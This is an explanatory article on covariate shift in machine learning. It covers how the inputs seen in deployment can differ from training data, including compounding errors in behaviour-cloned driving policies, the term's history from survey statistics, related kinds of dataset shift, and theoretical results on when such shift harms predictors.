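# Covariate Shift in Supervised Prediction and Sequential Decision Making

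## Background: predictors, policies and the data they are judged on

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a predictor receives in use are distributed differently from those it was trained on, but the correct output for any given input stays the same. It takes a special form when the predictor acts on the world, because its outputs then affect which inputs it receives next.

Driving software shows the whole problem in one case. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested six leading models that drive a car from camera images. The usual benchmark for such models, NAVSIM, presents one frame from a recording of a human driver and scores the four-second plan that the model makes from it. On frames of turns, the four models with a NAVSIM score made a successful plan 86–95% of the time. Gao and colleagues then put all six into photorealistic simulators and let them drive, so that each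 plan moved the car and the next image showed the road from wherever the car had got to. Even under a laxer rule, the six completed only 36% of the turns on average, and the best of them 68%. When a turn failed, the car most often ran off the road or into something standing beside it. (Other traffic had little to do with it: at-fault collisions with other vehicles made up about a tenth of the failures.)

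The correct way to take a turn is the same in both tests, but the images differ. Every NAVSIM frame shows the road from a position where a human driver had put the car, or from very near one. When a car has drifted wide and points a few degrees off course, its model receives images of a kind that the recordings barely contain.

### Supervised prediction

In supervised learning the data are pairs (x, y). The input x, which statisticians call a covariate, is what the predictor receives: a road image, say. The output y is what it should produce, such as the angle at which the human held the wheel. A joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of every pair, and it splits into two factors:

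p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The marginal distribution p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and the conditional distribution p(y | x) describes which outputs go with a given input. In driving, p(x) puts nearly all its weight on images of straight road on a motorway, but not in an old town centre. Even so, p(y | x) could be identical in the two places, meaning that people shown the same image would steer the same way.

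A loss ℓ puts a number on how bad a prediction f(x) is when the true output is y. Three losses matter here:

- The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.
- The squared loss, (f(x) − y)², suits numerical outputs such as steering angles. One large error costs more than several small ones that add up to it.
- The log loss applies to predictors that output probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually occurred: about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Minimizing it is the same thing as maximum likelihood.

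The risk of a predictor is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from p

R(f) cannot be computed directly because p is unknown. It is usually estimated by averaging the loss on examples held out from training. Gerchinovitz, in *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, sets out two assumptions behind the theory of this estimate: the training pairs are drawn independently from a single distribution, and the data the predictor is later used on come from that same distribution. The shorthand "i.i.d. data" (independent and identically distributed) makes it easy to forget that the second assumption is about future data.

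Lecture slides from ISTA, a research institute in Austria, give the argument for held-out testing. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Each test pair has distribution p, so the expected loss on each is R(f), provided that f was chosen without looking at the test pairs. The expected test error is therefore also R(f). Because the test pairs are independent, the test error is rarely far from this value. For the 0-1 loss and m test examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the test error differs from the true error rate by t or more in a given direction by exp(−2mt²). Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* uses this bound to calculate that roughly 15,000 examples are enough for a margin of 0.01 with 95% confidence.

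The distribution p enters this argument in two places, as the source of the test pairs and in the definition of R(f). If the test pairs come from p but people then use f on pairs from some other distribution q, every step of the argument still holds, and the test error is still an excellent estimate of the risk under p. But it isn't an estimate of the risk under q, and adding more test examples from p doesn't change that.

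Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes learning as selection. A learner starts with a set of candidate rules, called the model class, and uses data to pick a predictor f that should predict well. The class might be all straight-line functions of the input, or all the settings of the weights in one neural network. Learning can only return a rule from the class, so the class needs to contain a good one. But in a very large class, a poor rule is more likely to fit the data by luck and be selected. Seldin illustrates this with archers who get one trial shot each to qualify for a competition. If enough poor archers try, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and qualify.

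A learning problem is realizable if the model class contains the true relation between input and output, and misspecified if it does not. If the right steering angle is a curved function of what the camera sees, and the class contains only straight-line functions, the problem is misspecified, and more data will at best help find the best straight-line approximation. In practice people seldom know which case they are in, but realizability is a more plausible assumption for a large neural network than for a linear model.

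### States, actions and policies

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a compact notation for predictors that choose actions. A toy example of a road can introduce it.

The road has three positions: centre, shoulder and ditch. The car's position is the state s. At each step the driver chooses an action a, which is left, straight or right. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. On this road it leaves nothing to chance:

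- From the centre, straight keeps the car in the centre and right takes it onto the shoulder. (A wall makes left the same as straight.)
- From the shoulder, left brings the car back to the centre, and anything else puts it in the ditch.
- From the ditch, nothing gets it out.

Each step has a cost C(s, a) between 0 and 1. Here a step in the ditch has cost 1 and every other step has cost 0. The horizon T is the number of steps in the task. This drive starts in the centre and has T = 4.

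A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The rule can be the same at every step or differ between steps. The total cost J(π) is the expected sum of the costs over the T steps when π chooses the actions. The expert, written π⋆, is the policy that the learner should imitate. It need not be perfect, or even especially good. On the toy road, the expert goes straight in the centre and steers left anywhere else. Starting from the centre, it never leaves, so J(π⋆) = 0.

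Demonstrations record the states the expert visited and the actions it took there. Behaviour cloning turns them into a supervised dataset, with the state as input and the expert's action as output. The model class is now a set Π of policies. Behaviour cloning pools the pairs from all the recordings, chooses the policy in Π with the smallest average loss on them, and lets that policy act. The loss ℓ(s, π) measures how much π disagrees with the expert in state s. It stands in for the true cost C, which the learner often never observes.

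Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call this the dominant approach to imitation from recorded data. They write H for the horizon and maximize rewards, whereas Ross and colleagues minimize costs, but these differences are not substantive. Realizability here means that π⋆ belongs to Π. Foster and colleagues also point out that the examples within one recording depend on each other. A thousand consecutive frames from one drive are much less informative than a thousand frames from different drives.

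In every demonstration on the toy road, the expert is in the centre and goes straight. Suppose cloning produces a policy that goes straight everywhere, including on the shoulder, except that on one in ten steps in the centre it misreads the image and goes right. The policy's actions on the shoulder don't affect the training loss, since the expert never went there, and "straight" is the only action in the data. Testing the policy on new demonstrations from the same expert would correctly give an error rate of 10%.

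Now let it drive. The table gives the probability of each state at each step, and the average over the four steps.

| State | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.86 |
| Shoulder | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.07 |
| Ditch | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The last column is the state distribution of the policy, written d_π. For the expert, d_π⋆ puts all its weight on the centre. The total cost of the cloned policy is 0.1 + 0.19 = 0.29, from the two steps at which the car may be in the ditch. As a general formula, with C_π(s) for the expected cost of the policy's action in state s:

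J(π) = T · E[C_π(s)], with s drawn from d_π

The same policy's error rate also rises, from 10% to about 23%, under its own state distribution. It disagrees with the expert a tenth of the time in the centre, and always on the shoulder and in the ditch.

Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that minimizes

E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_π⋆

whereas a learner that has to act with its own policy would like to minimize

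E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_π

The policy appears twice in the second expression, in the loss and in the distribution. This makes the expression hard to optimize because, as Ross and colleagues note, the only way to sample from d_π is to run π and observe the states it visits.

They also tested a version of the toy road in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. One lap took about 1,000 steps. Their learner was a linear function of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image. This class was almost certainly misspecified, since people don't steer by weighted sums of pixels. Adding more laps of human driving to the training data did not reduce falls per lap. The laps were much alike, and hardly any contained a recovery.

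The same two distributions arise in photorealistic driving. Gao and colleagues measured how often the plans of one model, garage, left a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path over a two-second horizon. Inside junctions, this happened on 2–3% of frames when the plans started from the recorded positions, and on 12% when they started from positions that garage had reached by its own driving.

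Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to imitation. The learner receives a numerical reward or penalty for its actions instead of examples from an expert, and looks for a policy with the best total. It can collect this experience by acting or use records of what another policy did.

### How well recorded data predict driving

This does not show how much the gap matters in practice, because a policy with a small enough error on the expert's states might rarely leave them.

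Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and compared each network's error on recorded data with the share of trips it completed. Among the half of the networks with the lowest recorded error, the correlation between squared steering error and success in a town not used for training had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two of the networks had similar errors on the recordings, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. Different state distributions may not fully explain this gap, because the network that crashed also made a large, brief mistake in a turn on the recording, which averaging over many frames hid.

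More recent work finds similar reversals. In experiments with openpilot, an open-source driving program, *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that a longer run of imitation on recorded data gave the smallest displacement error in its family of variants but added the most at-fault failures. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) compared policies that imitate an automatic controller on a real vehicle. The policy that copied the controller's steering most closely did not stay closest to the intended path.

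Plain behaviour cloning can also work. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) cloned the simulator's autopilot from about 3.3 hours of recordings, and the resulting policy drove for hours without a collision, including on routes outside its training data. The conditions were easy, since there was no other traffic and the policy received lane positions from the simulator's own map, and the result is the author's observation rather than a controlled measurement. Still, the policy made 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour, so it was clearly stable over long runs.

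Kieto seems to go too far in calling a low error on held-out recordings necessary, though not sufficient, for good driving. In the town where Codevilla and colleagues collected their training data, one network completed 92% of its trips and another completed 76%, although the first had twice the squared error. The two networks differed only in their regularization (a restraint on overfitting).

Changing the states on which they measured the error did help. When they added recordings in which random disturbances pushed the car around, the correlation between squared error and success rose from 0.39 to 0.54. When they added views from cameras facing to either side, which resemble the view from a car pointing the wrong way, the correlation rose to 0.77.

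## What covariate shift is and where the idea came from

When Codevilla and colleagues added views from sideways cameras to their recordings, they changed which images the test contained. They did not change how a car in a given position ought to steer. Covariate shift is a change of this kind. Call p the source distribution, which the training data come from, and q the target distribution, on which people use and judge the predictor. Covariate shift means that

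p(x) ≠ q(x), while p(y | x) = q(y | x)

The equality covers the whole conditional distribution, so it fails if y becomes noisier, even when the best guess of y at each x stays the same. It also has no meaning at an input that never occurs under p, because p(y | x) is undefined there. *Learning under Differing Training and Test Distributions* (Bickel, 2009) states the usual extra condition that any input possible under the target distribution is also possible under the source distribution.

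### Neighbouring kinds of shift

The split of the joint distribution into p(x) and p(y | x) has a counterpart that starts from the output:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sorts the main kinds of shift by which of these four factors change. The table adds sample selection bias, which doesn't fit the scheme neatly.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Medical example |
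|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each x occurs | y given x | A smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but a given smoking history carries the same risk of lung cancer |
| Label shift (or prior probability shift) | How often each y occurs | x given y | In an epidemic more patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | y given x | Possibly how often each x occurs | A new drug lowers the death rate among patients with identical records |
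| Sample selection bias | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection | A study includes some patients and leaves out others |

Amos Storkey gave the smoking example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). The book uses "dataset shift" to mean any change in the joint distribution.

Label shift is easy to confuse with covariate shift because it usually changes p(x) too, but it also changes p(y | x). Suppose 80% of flu patients have a fever, and 10% of other patients do. When 5% of all patients have flu, the probability that a feverish patient has it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. When 30% of patients have flu, the same calculation gives 77%. Flu patients are as likely to have a fever as before, but a rule that correctly estimated the probability of flu from symptoms before the epidemic now gives estimates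 that are far too low.

Sample selection bias describes how a dataset came about, and its effect depends on what drove the selection. Write v = 1 if a patient gets into the data. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, v = 1) = p(y | x) · p(v = 1 | x, y) / p(v = 1 | x)

Bickel's example is a clinical study for which doctors choose patients by their recorded features, before anyone knows the outcome. Selection then depends on x alone, the fraction equals 1, and the study differs from the wider patient population only by covariate shift. If patients who recover tend to skip the follow-up visit, their outcomes are missing. Selection then depends on y, and sick patients are overrepresented even among patients with the same x. A study of a rare disease might instead recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. If it selects them by diagnosis alone, the result is label shift.

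Selecting data points by x alone preserves p(y | x), so it can also be used to create covariate shift deliberately. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a prediction model for tabular data, does this by drawing a random centre among the inputs and favouring data points near it, with a weight that falls exponentially with distance.

### From survey weights to machine learning

Statisticians knew about this problem long before it was called covariate shift. A health survey may sample rural residents at four times the rate of urban ones to have enough of them to study. To estimate national figures, the analyst then gives each rural answer a quarter of the weight of an urban one. The analyst knows the right weights because the survey's designers set the sampling rates.

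Economists often have no such control. The economist James Heckman's 1979 work, which later won a Nobel Prize, dealt with linear regression on data that nobody had selected at random. Wages are a natural example, because a dataset of wages contains only people who have jobs. With one input x, such as years of schooling, Heckman's model has two parts:

- The outcome is y = βx + ε, where ε is noise.
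- The outcome appears in the data only if γx + ν > 0, where ν is another noise term.

Among the recorded cases, the average outcome at a given x is βx + E[ε | ν > −γx]. If the two noise terms are independent, the expectation is zero and only covariate shift remains, as Storkey notes. But people who could earn more than is usual for their schooling are probably also more likely to take a job. If so, the noise terms are correlated, the expectation varies with x, and a line fitted to the recorded wages has the wrong slope. Heckman assumed that both terms are Gaussian, which gives the expectation a known form, so an analyst can estimate it and subtract it.

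The literature on incomplete data has its own name for the harmless case. Outcomes are "missing at random" if the chance that one is missing depends on x but not on y. (The name is a little misleading, since the dependence on x can be as strong as you like.)

Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The setting was sample surveys and designed experiments, in which the covariate x follows one distribution in the observations and another in the population. Shimodaira wanted to predict outcomes in the population with a parametric model that might be misspecified, and asked how much weight each observation should get when fitting it. For large samples and a misspecified model, the best weight is the ratio of the population density to the observed density at x, which survey statisticians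 already used. Shimodaira later wrote that this weighting was not the paper's main contribution. The focus was on moderate-sized samples, for which the best weights lie between that ratio and no weighting, and on a criterion for choosing the weights.

At a workshop in Tokyo some years later, the statistician Shun-ichi Amari asked why the problem was called covariate shift. Shimodaira replied that the term had been invented for the title of a paper, and later called it "a failure" as an attempt to indicate the context. By then Shimodaira had moved on to evolutionary trees, partly for lack of a good application.

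Machine learning researchers applied the idea to practical problems. Bickel traces its route into the field through Bianca Zadrozny's 2004 work on selection bias in classifiers. In 2006 NIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted a workshop on learning when training and test inputs have different distributions, which led to the book on dataset shift. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, took the term from Shimodaira, defined it for training and test inputs, and applied the idea to brain-computer interfaces, whose signals drift between the training session and later use. They listed spam filtering and bioinformatics as other likely cases.

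The new users had different information from the survey statisticians. A spam filter's designer doesn't know the probability that a given email got into the training set, and usually has no list of the emails left out, but does have plenty of unlabelled emails from the target inbox. Much of the work between 2004 and 2009 was about estimating the weights from a labelled and an unlabelled set of inputs.

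"Internal covariate shift" is a different use of the phrase, from work on batch normalization, a technique for training deep neural networks. As a network trains, the weights of its early layers change, which changes the distribution of the numbers those layers pass to later ones. This happens even if the training data and the data in use have identical distributions. A layer in the middle of the network also has no fixed relation p(y | x), because its most useful output depends on later layers that are changing too.

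### The same change with different inputs recorded

Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends on what x contains. Suppose a disease affects 10% of young patients and 40% of old ones at every hospital. A model is trained at a hospital where 20% of patients are old, then used at one where 80% are.

If age is among the model's inputs, this is pure covariate shift, because the mix of ages differs between the hospitals but the risk at each age is the same. If the model's only input is blood type, and blood type is unrelated to both age and the disease, there is concept shift and no covariate shift. The inputs then have the same distribution at both hospitals, but the risk for a patient of any blood type is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% at the first hospital and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34% at the second.

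In most real datasets, the inputs give partial information about the missing variable. Suppose the record includes whether a patient wears reading glasses, and that 90% of old patients and 20% of young patients do.

| Risk of disease for | First hospital (20% old) | Second hospital (80% old) |
|---|---|---|
| A young patient | 10% | 10% |
| An old patient | 40% | 40% |
| A patient of unknown age | 16% | 34% |
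| A patient with reading glasses | 26% | 38% |
| A patient without reading glasses | 11% | 20% |

The share of patients with glasses goes from 34% to 76%, so p(x) changes. The overall rate of disease, p(y), also changes, and so does the risk given glasses, p(y | x). *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the normal situation: an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome, and a change in its distribution can change p(x), p(y), p(x | y) and p(y | x) all at once. (The paper uses "covariate shift" for any change in p(x), a looser definition than the one here.) The joint distribution of x and y given the unrecorded variable stays fixed, but that is little help to someone who hasn't recorded it.

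So whether two hospitals differ by covariate shift depends on which inputs the model uses. Adding an input often helps make p(y | x) the same at both hospitals, as recording age does here. But if the hospitals calibrate a blood test differently, adding its result to x can make p(y | x) differ where it didn't before.

### Checking the assumption

Suppose the second hospital sends its patients' ages but not their diagnoses. The ages show that p(x) has changed, but they give no information about q(y | x), no matter how many are collected. They are equally consistent with a 40% risk and a 5% risk among old patients.

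Unlabelled inputs can sometimes be enough to rule out label shift. In the flu example, 80% of flu patients and 10% of the others have a fever, so under label shift between 10% and 80% of all patients must have a fever. If 90% of the new patients do, we can rule out label shift without diagnosing anyone. Covariate shift allows q(x) to be anything, so we can't rule it out from unlabelled inputs alone.

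If someone has only unlabelled target data and suspects that both factors have changed, Bickel advises assuming covariate shift anyway and correcting at least for the change in the inputs. In Bickel's experiments, this could improve on ignoring the shift. It is a reasonable default, but it provides no evidence that the assumption is true.

Even labelled target data may not show whether the covariate shift assumption holds. Shai Ben-David, in a comment printed in the book on dataset shift, called the assumption "practically vacuous" unless one also restricts how y may depend on x. Suppose every training label is 1 and every target label is 0. If the two sets share no inputs, a single unchanging rule could still have produced all the labels, with the source distribution covering only inputs the rule labels 1 and the target distribution only inputs it labels 0. Image datasets usually share no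 inputs, because two photographs are almost never identical pixel for pixel. A restriction on the rule, for example that a linear function of x approximates the labels well, gives the assumption content.

The difficulty disappears with only two age groups, because both hospitals have old patients. Diagnoses for a hundred of them at the second hospital would easily distinguish a 40% risk from a 5% one. Storkey thought some check of this sort was unavoidable in practice, and that only "the most foolhardy practitioner" would rely on predictions without ever validating them in the new setting.

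Without labels, the best guide to whether p(y | x) has changed is knowledge of how x and y come about. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) starts from the idea that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect usually doesn't depend on how often each cause occurs. If x causes y, then p(y | x) describes the mechanism, and a change in p(x) gives no reason to expect a change in p(y | x). The paper's example is predicting how cells splice genetic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may well be the same.

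If y causes x, the mechanism is p(x | y), and p(y | x) depends on both that mechanism and how frequent each cause is. Flu causes fever, so the epidemic changed the probability that someone with a fever has flu. Label shift is the natural assumption when y causes x.

The argument can be tested. If p(x) contains no information about p(y | x), extra unlabelled inputs should not help predict an effect from its cause, though they might help predict a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues reviewed three earlier studies of learning with unlabelled data and found their results consistent with this, which supports the argument indirectly. The argument also applies only when no hidden variable affects both x and y, so it doesn't cover the reading glasses example.

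A common example of covariate shift looks doubtful. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, describe hospitals whose patients differ in demographics while the diagnostic relation between symptoms and disease stays the same. But diseases cause symptoms, so if an older population has more of the disease, a patient with the same symptoms is more likely to have it, just as a patient with a fever is during an epidemic. The example works if the model's inputs include the demographic variables that drive the disease rate as well as the symptoms, but generally not if they include only the symptoms.

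### How often real shifts are of this kind

In tabular data, pure covariate shift seems to be uncommon among the shifts that seriously reduce accuracy. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on census and traffic data from one place or year and tested them on data from another. They found 169 pairs of source and target where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and asked how much of each fall came from a change in p(y | x).

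*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a method for dividing a drop in a model's performance between changes in p(x) and changes in p(y | x). Some inputs occur almost exclusively in the source or in the target, so outcomes can't be compared at every x. The method therefore constructs a shared distribution of inputs, with density proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the source and target densities. The shared density is large only where both of these are. The method computes the model's loss on the shared inputs with source outcomes and again with target outcomes, and attributes the difference to the change in p(y | x). It attributes the rest of the drop, which comes from moving between the shared inputs and those of the source and target, to the change in p(x).

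By this measure, changes in p(y | x) accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.) For a model of taxi data moved from New York to Bogotá, they accounted for all of a 16-point fall. Among the natural shifts, changes in p(x) dominated only in shifts over time, such as a model of public health insurance coverage trained on 2010 data and tested on 2017 data. Liu, Wang and colleagues had to create a strong covariate shift artificially, by sampling mostly young Californians for training and mostly older ones for testing.

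One of their cases parallels the hospital example, but with data on real people. A model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Changes in p(y | x) accounted for 89% of the drop. When the researchers added a variable for English-language ability, accuracy rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico and hardly changed in California, which shrank the gap from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent difference in how people's characteristics relate to their income came from the first model's lack of this variable.

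These percentages don't measure how common covariate shift is among all shifts, because Liu, Wang and colleagues counted only pairs with a large fall in accuracy. That excludes any change in p(x) that leaves a model about as accurate as before. They also looked at five standard benchmarks in which a model trained on the largest demographic group, such as white men, makes predictions for the smallest, such as non-white women. The model did nearly as well as the best model of its type for the smaller group, so the relation between x and y carried over quite well.

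Later work has mostly accepted the finding for tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extended the comparison to 7,650 shifts between places and attributed the frequent changes in p(y | x) to missing variables and hidden common causes. Reddy and colleagues also found hidden common causes to be widespread in tabular benchmarks. They suggest this explains why, in an earlier study of 16 datasets, models that used every available column did better in new settings than models restricted to the causes of y. A column that causes nothing can still carry information about an unrecorded variable, as reading glasses do about age.

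The assumption is more plausible for images and text. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a photograph's label is normally whatever a person says on looking at it, so the input contains nearly everything that determines the output. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a simple example, a cat and dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The cartoons look very different from the photographs, but people still agree about which ones show cats.

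Driving demonstrations are mostly like the photographs, since the same expert would do the same thing in the same situation anywhere. But this holds only as far as the recording contains what the expert responded to. If a driver pulls over on hearing a siren, a camera-only recording shows a car pulling over on a clear road, and how often that happens can differ between towns.

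## When a change of inputs harms a predictor

Under covariate shift the ideal prediction at each input stays the same, so a predictor that already makes it everywhere has nothing to relearn. Its average loss can still rise, if the target has more of the inputs whose outputs are noisy, but no other predictor would do better there. The avoidable kind of harm, where some other predictor would have had a lower risk on the target, can arise in three ways:

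- The model is misspecified, so the best fit depends on where the data lie.
- The target puts much of its weight on inputs that are rare in the source.
- The target includes inputs that never occur in the source.

### Why a correct model is safe in the long run

Take a model that gives a probability p_θ(y | x) to each output, where θ stands for its parameters. Suppose it is well-specified, the statisticians' term for realizable: for some value θ⋆, p_θ⋆(y | x) is the true relation. At any single input x, the expected log loss of θ exceeds that of θ⋆ by

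E[log p_θ⋆(y | x) − log p_θ(y | x)] = KL(p_θ⋆ ‖ p_θ) ≥ 0, with y drawn from p_θ⋆(y | x)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. So θ⋆ is at least as good as any other θ at every input, and therefore minimizes the risk under any distribution of inputs, including the source and the target. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ with the smallest log loss on the source data, and it converges to θ⋆ as the amount of data grows.

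This leaves open whether other parameter values do equally well on the source. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, therefore also require the source risk to curve upwards around θ⋆. If every patient in the source is 40 years old, a model can attribute any part of a patient's risk to age and fit the data equally well. Maximum likelihood then cannot find the right coefficient for age, and the error will show on a target with patients of all ages.

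Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* shows that when the model is well specified and the sample is large, ordinary maximum likelihood is at least as good as any version that weights examples unequally. It left open what happens with limited data and whether a method not based on weighting could do better.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answered both. Once the number of source examples n passes a threshold, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

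excess target risk ≤ c · Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

The excess risk is the amount by which the target risk exceeds that of θ⋆, d is the number of parameters, and c is a constant. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which describe how sharply the expected log loss curves around θ⋆ under the source and under the target. I_S⁻¹ is large in directions where the source data determine the parameters poorly, and I_T is large in directions where parameter errors raise the target risk most. The trace Tr of their product combines the two into one number. Ge and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n by more than a constant factor for every possible θ⋆. Plain maximum likelihood on source data is therefore optimal in this sense, up to constants and the logarithm. The result does not require the ratio of target to source density to be bounded.

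### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose y = x² without noise, and the model class is the set of straight lines. In the source, 90% of inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and 10% are uniform on [1, 2]. In the target, 10% are uniform on [0, 1] and 90% are uniform on [1, 2]. Under squared loss, the best line has slope Cov(x, y) / Var(x) and passes through (E[x], E[y]).

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
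| Average of x | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Average of y | 0.533 | 2.133 |
| Variance of x | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| Covariance of x and y | 0.280 | 0.413 |
| Best line | 1.615x − 0.436 | 2.385x − 1.205 |
| Mean squared error of the best source line | 0.063 | 0.260 |
| Mean squared error of the best target line | 0.260 | 0.063 |

The source line has a mean squared error of 0.039 on [0, 1] and 0.285 on [1, 2]. This trade-off is sensible for the source, which has only a tenth of its inputs in [1, 2], but the target has nine tenths of its inputs there. At x = 2, where the true value is 4, the source line predicts 2.79 and the target line predicts 3.56.

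More source data would not help, because infinitely many examples would give exactly the line 1.615x − 0.436. A held-out test on the source would give an error of 0.063, about a quarter of the line's error on the target. Another straight line would remove three quarters of the target error, so most of that error does not come from using a straight line.

Shimodaira's weights for misspecified models are the ratios of target to source density, here 1/9 on [0, 1] and 9 on [1, 2]. With enough data, weighting the source examples this way recovers the target line. Computing the weights requires some knowledge of the target inputs. Without any, the learner can't determine which line to return, because the same source data is compatible with either target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates a general theorem that covers learners that have no target inputs and must return a rule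 from their class. Such a learner can fail however many source examples it gets, even if every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target.

The problem disappears if the model also has a term for x², because the best fit is then y = x² under both distributions. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) generalizes this to any correct model that is linear in its coefficients: the best coefficients are the same however strongly one weights the examples towards the target.

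### Too few examples where they matter

A correct model can still do badly on the target for want of data. Ge and colleagues work this out for linear regression with d inputs and noise of variance 1. The source inputs are standard normal, and the target inputs are normal with mean α and variance σ² in each direction. The trace in their bound is then

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) = ‖α‖² + σ²d

With d = 10 and σ = 1, the trace is 10 if the mean does not move and 110 if it moves by a distance of 10, so reaching the same excess risk on the second target takes about eleven times as many source examples. The increase is due to leverage, meaning that the effect of a slope error on a prediction grows in proportion to the distance from the middle of the source data. Unlike the harm from misspecification, this harm shrinks as n grows.

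The source has almost no examples at a distance of 10 in one direction. Linear regression can still predict well there, but only because the same coefficients apply everywhere, so examples near the origin are informative about points far away. A more flexible model learns less about distant points from those examples. Suppose we replace the straight line in the earlier example with a separate constant for each of many short intervals. Then only about 100 of 1,000 source examples help fit the constants on [1, 2], where 90% of the target lies.

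Coverage therefore matters more for flexible methods. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) reviews results for kernel ridge regression, which can fit a very wide range of functions. Without reweighting, this method is optimal if the density ratio is bounded and the penalty on complexity is well chosen. If the ratio is unbounded but its square has a finite average, the optimality guarantee is for a reweighted version instead.

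### Inputs the source never contains

The previous section mentioned Ben-David's complaint that the covariate shift assumption has little content if the source and target share no inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves the point with an example. The source inputs are the odd multiples of some tiny number and the target inputs are the even multiples, all between 0 and 1. Every source label is 0. The target labels are all 1 in one possible world and all 0 in another.

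Covariate shift holds in both worlds, and the learner receives the same labelled odd points and unlabelled even points in both. For any rule the learner returns, the target error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one world the rule is wrong on at least half of the target, however much data the learner has. The learner would be no better off if the source produced even points so rarely that the sample was unlikely to include one.

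Ben-David and colleagues considered two further assumptions. One is that the source and target inputs are similar, meaning that any region where two rules in the class disagree has nearly the same probability under both. The other is that a single rule in the class has low error on both source and target. When both assumptions hold, simply fitting the source data is enough for learning, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing. Covariate shift with only one of the two is not enough for learning.

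Labels that alternate between neighbouring points are a theoretical worst case, and real relations are usually smoother. But *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that, for the task of estimating an average over the target, no degree of smoothness in the true relation can make up for poor coverage by the source. Poor coverage affects evaluation as well as learning. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that if the source lacks some of the target's inputs, even unlimited source data may not give a correct estimate of a predictor's target risk without further assumptions.

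Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assumed much more, namely a strong relationship between source and target and a small class that contains a perfect rule for the target. Even so, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger. Ge and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that the model is correct at every input, in the source as well as the target. Ben-David and Urner also show that in certain settings most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to get, and no more labelled examples are needed than in ordinary learning.

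### Whether a flexible enough model settles the matter

If misspecification causes the harm, the obvious remedy is a more complex model. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, already knew of the criticism that their field's corrections for covariate shift are unnecessary when the model is complex enough.

The criticism is right when data are ample and cover the inputs well. A neural network with enough source examples from both halves of [0, 2] would follow x² closely throughout, and reversing the shares of the two halves would make little difference. Sugiyama and colleagues replied that when data are limited, a very complex model has a huge variance, so in practice one has to choose a model of moderate complexity. The usual way to choose is to test candidates on held-out source data, but that test is biased under covariate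 shift.

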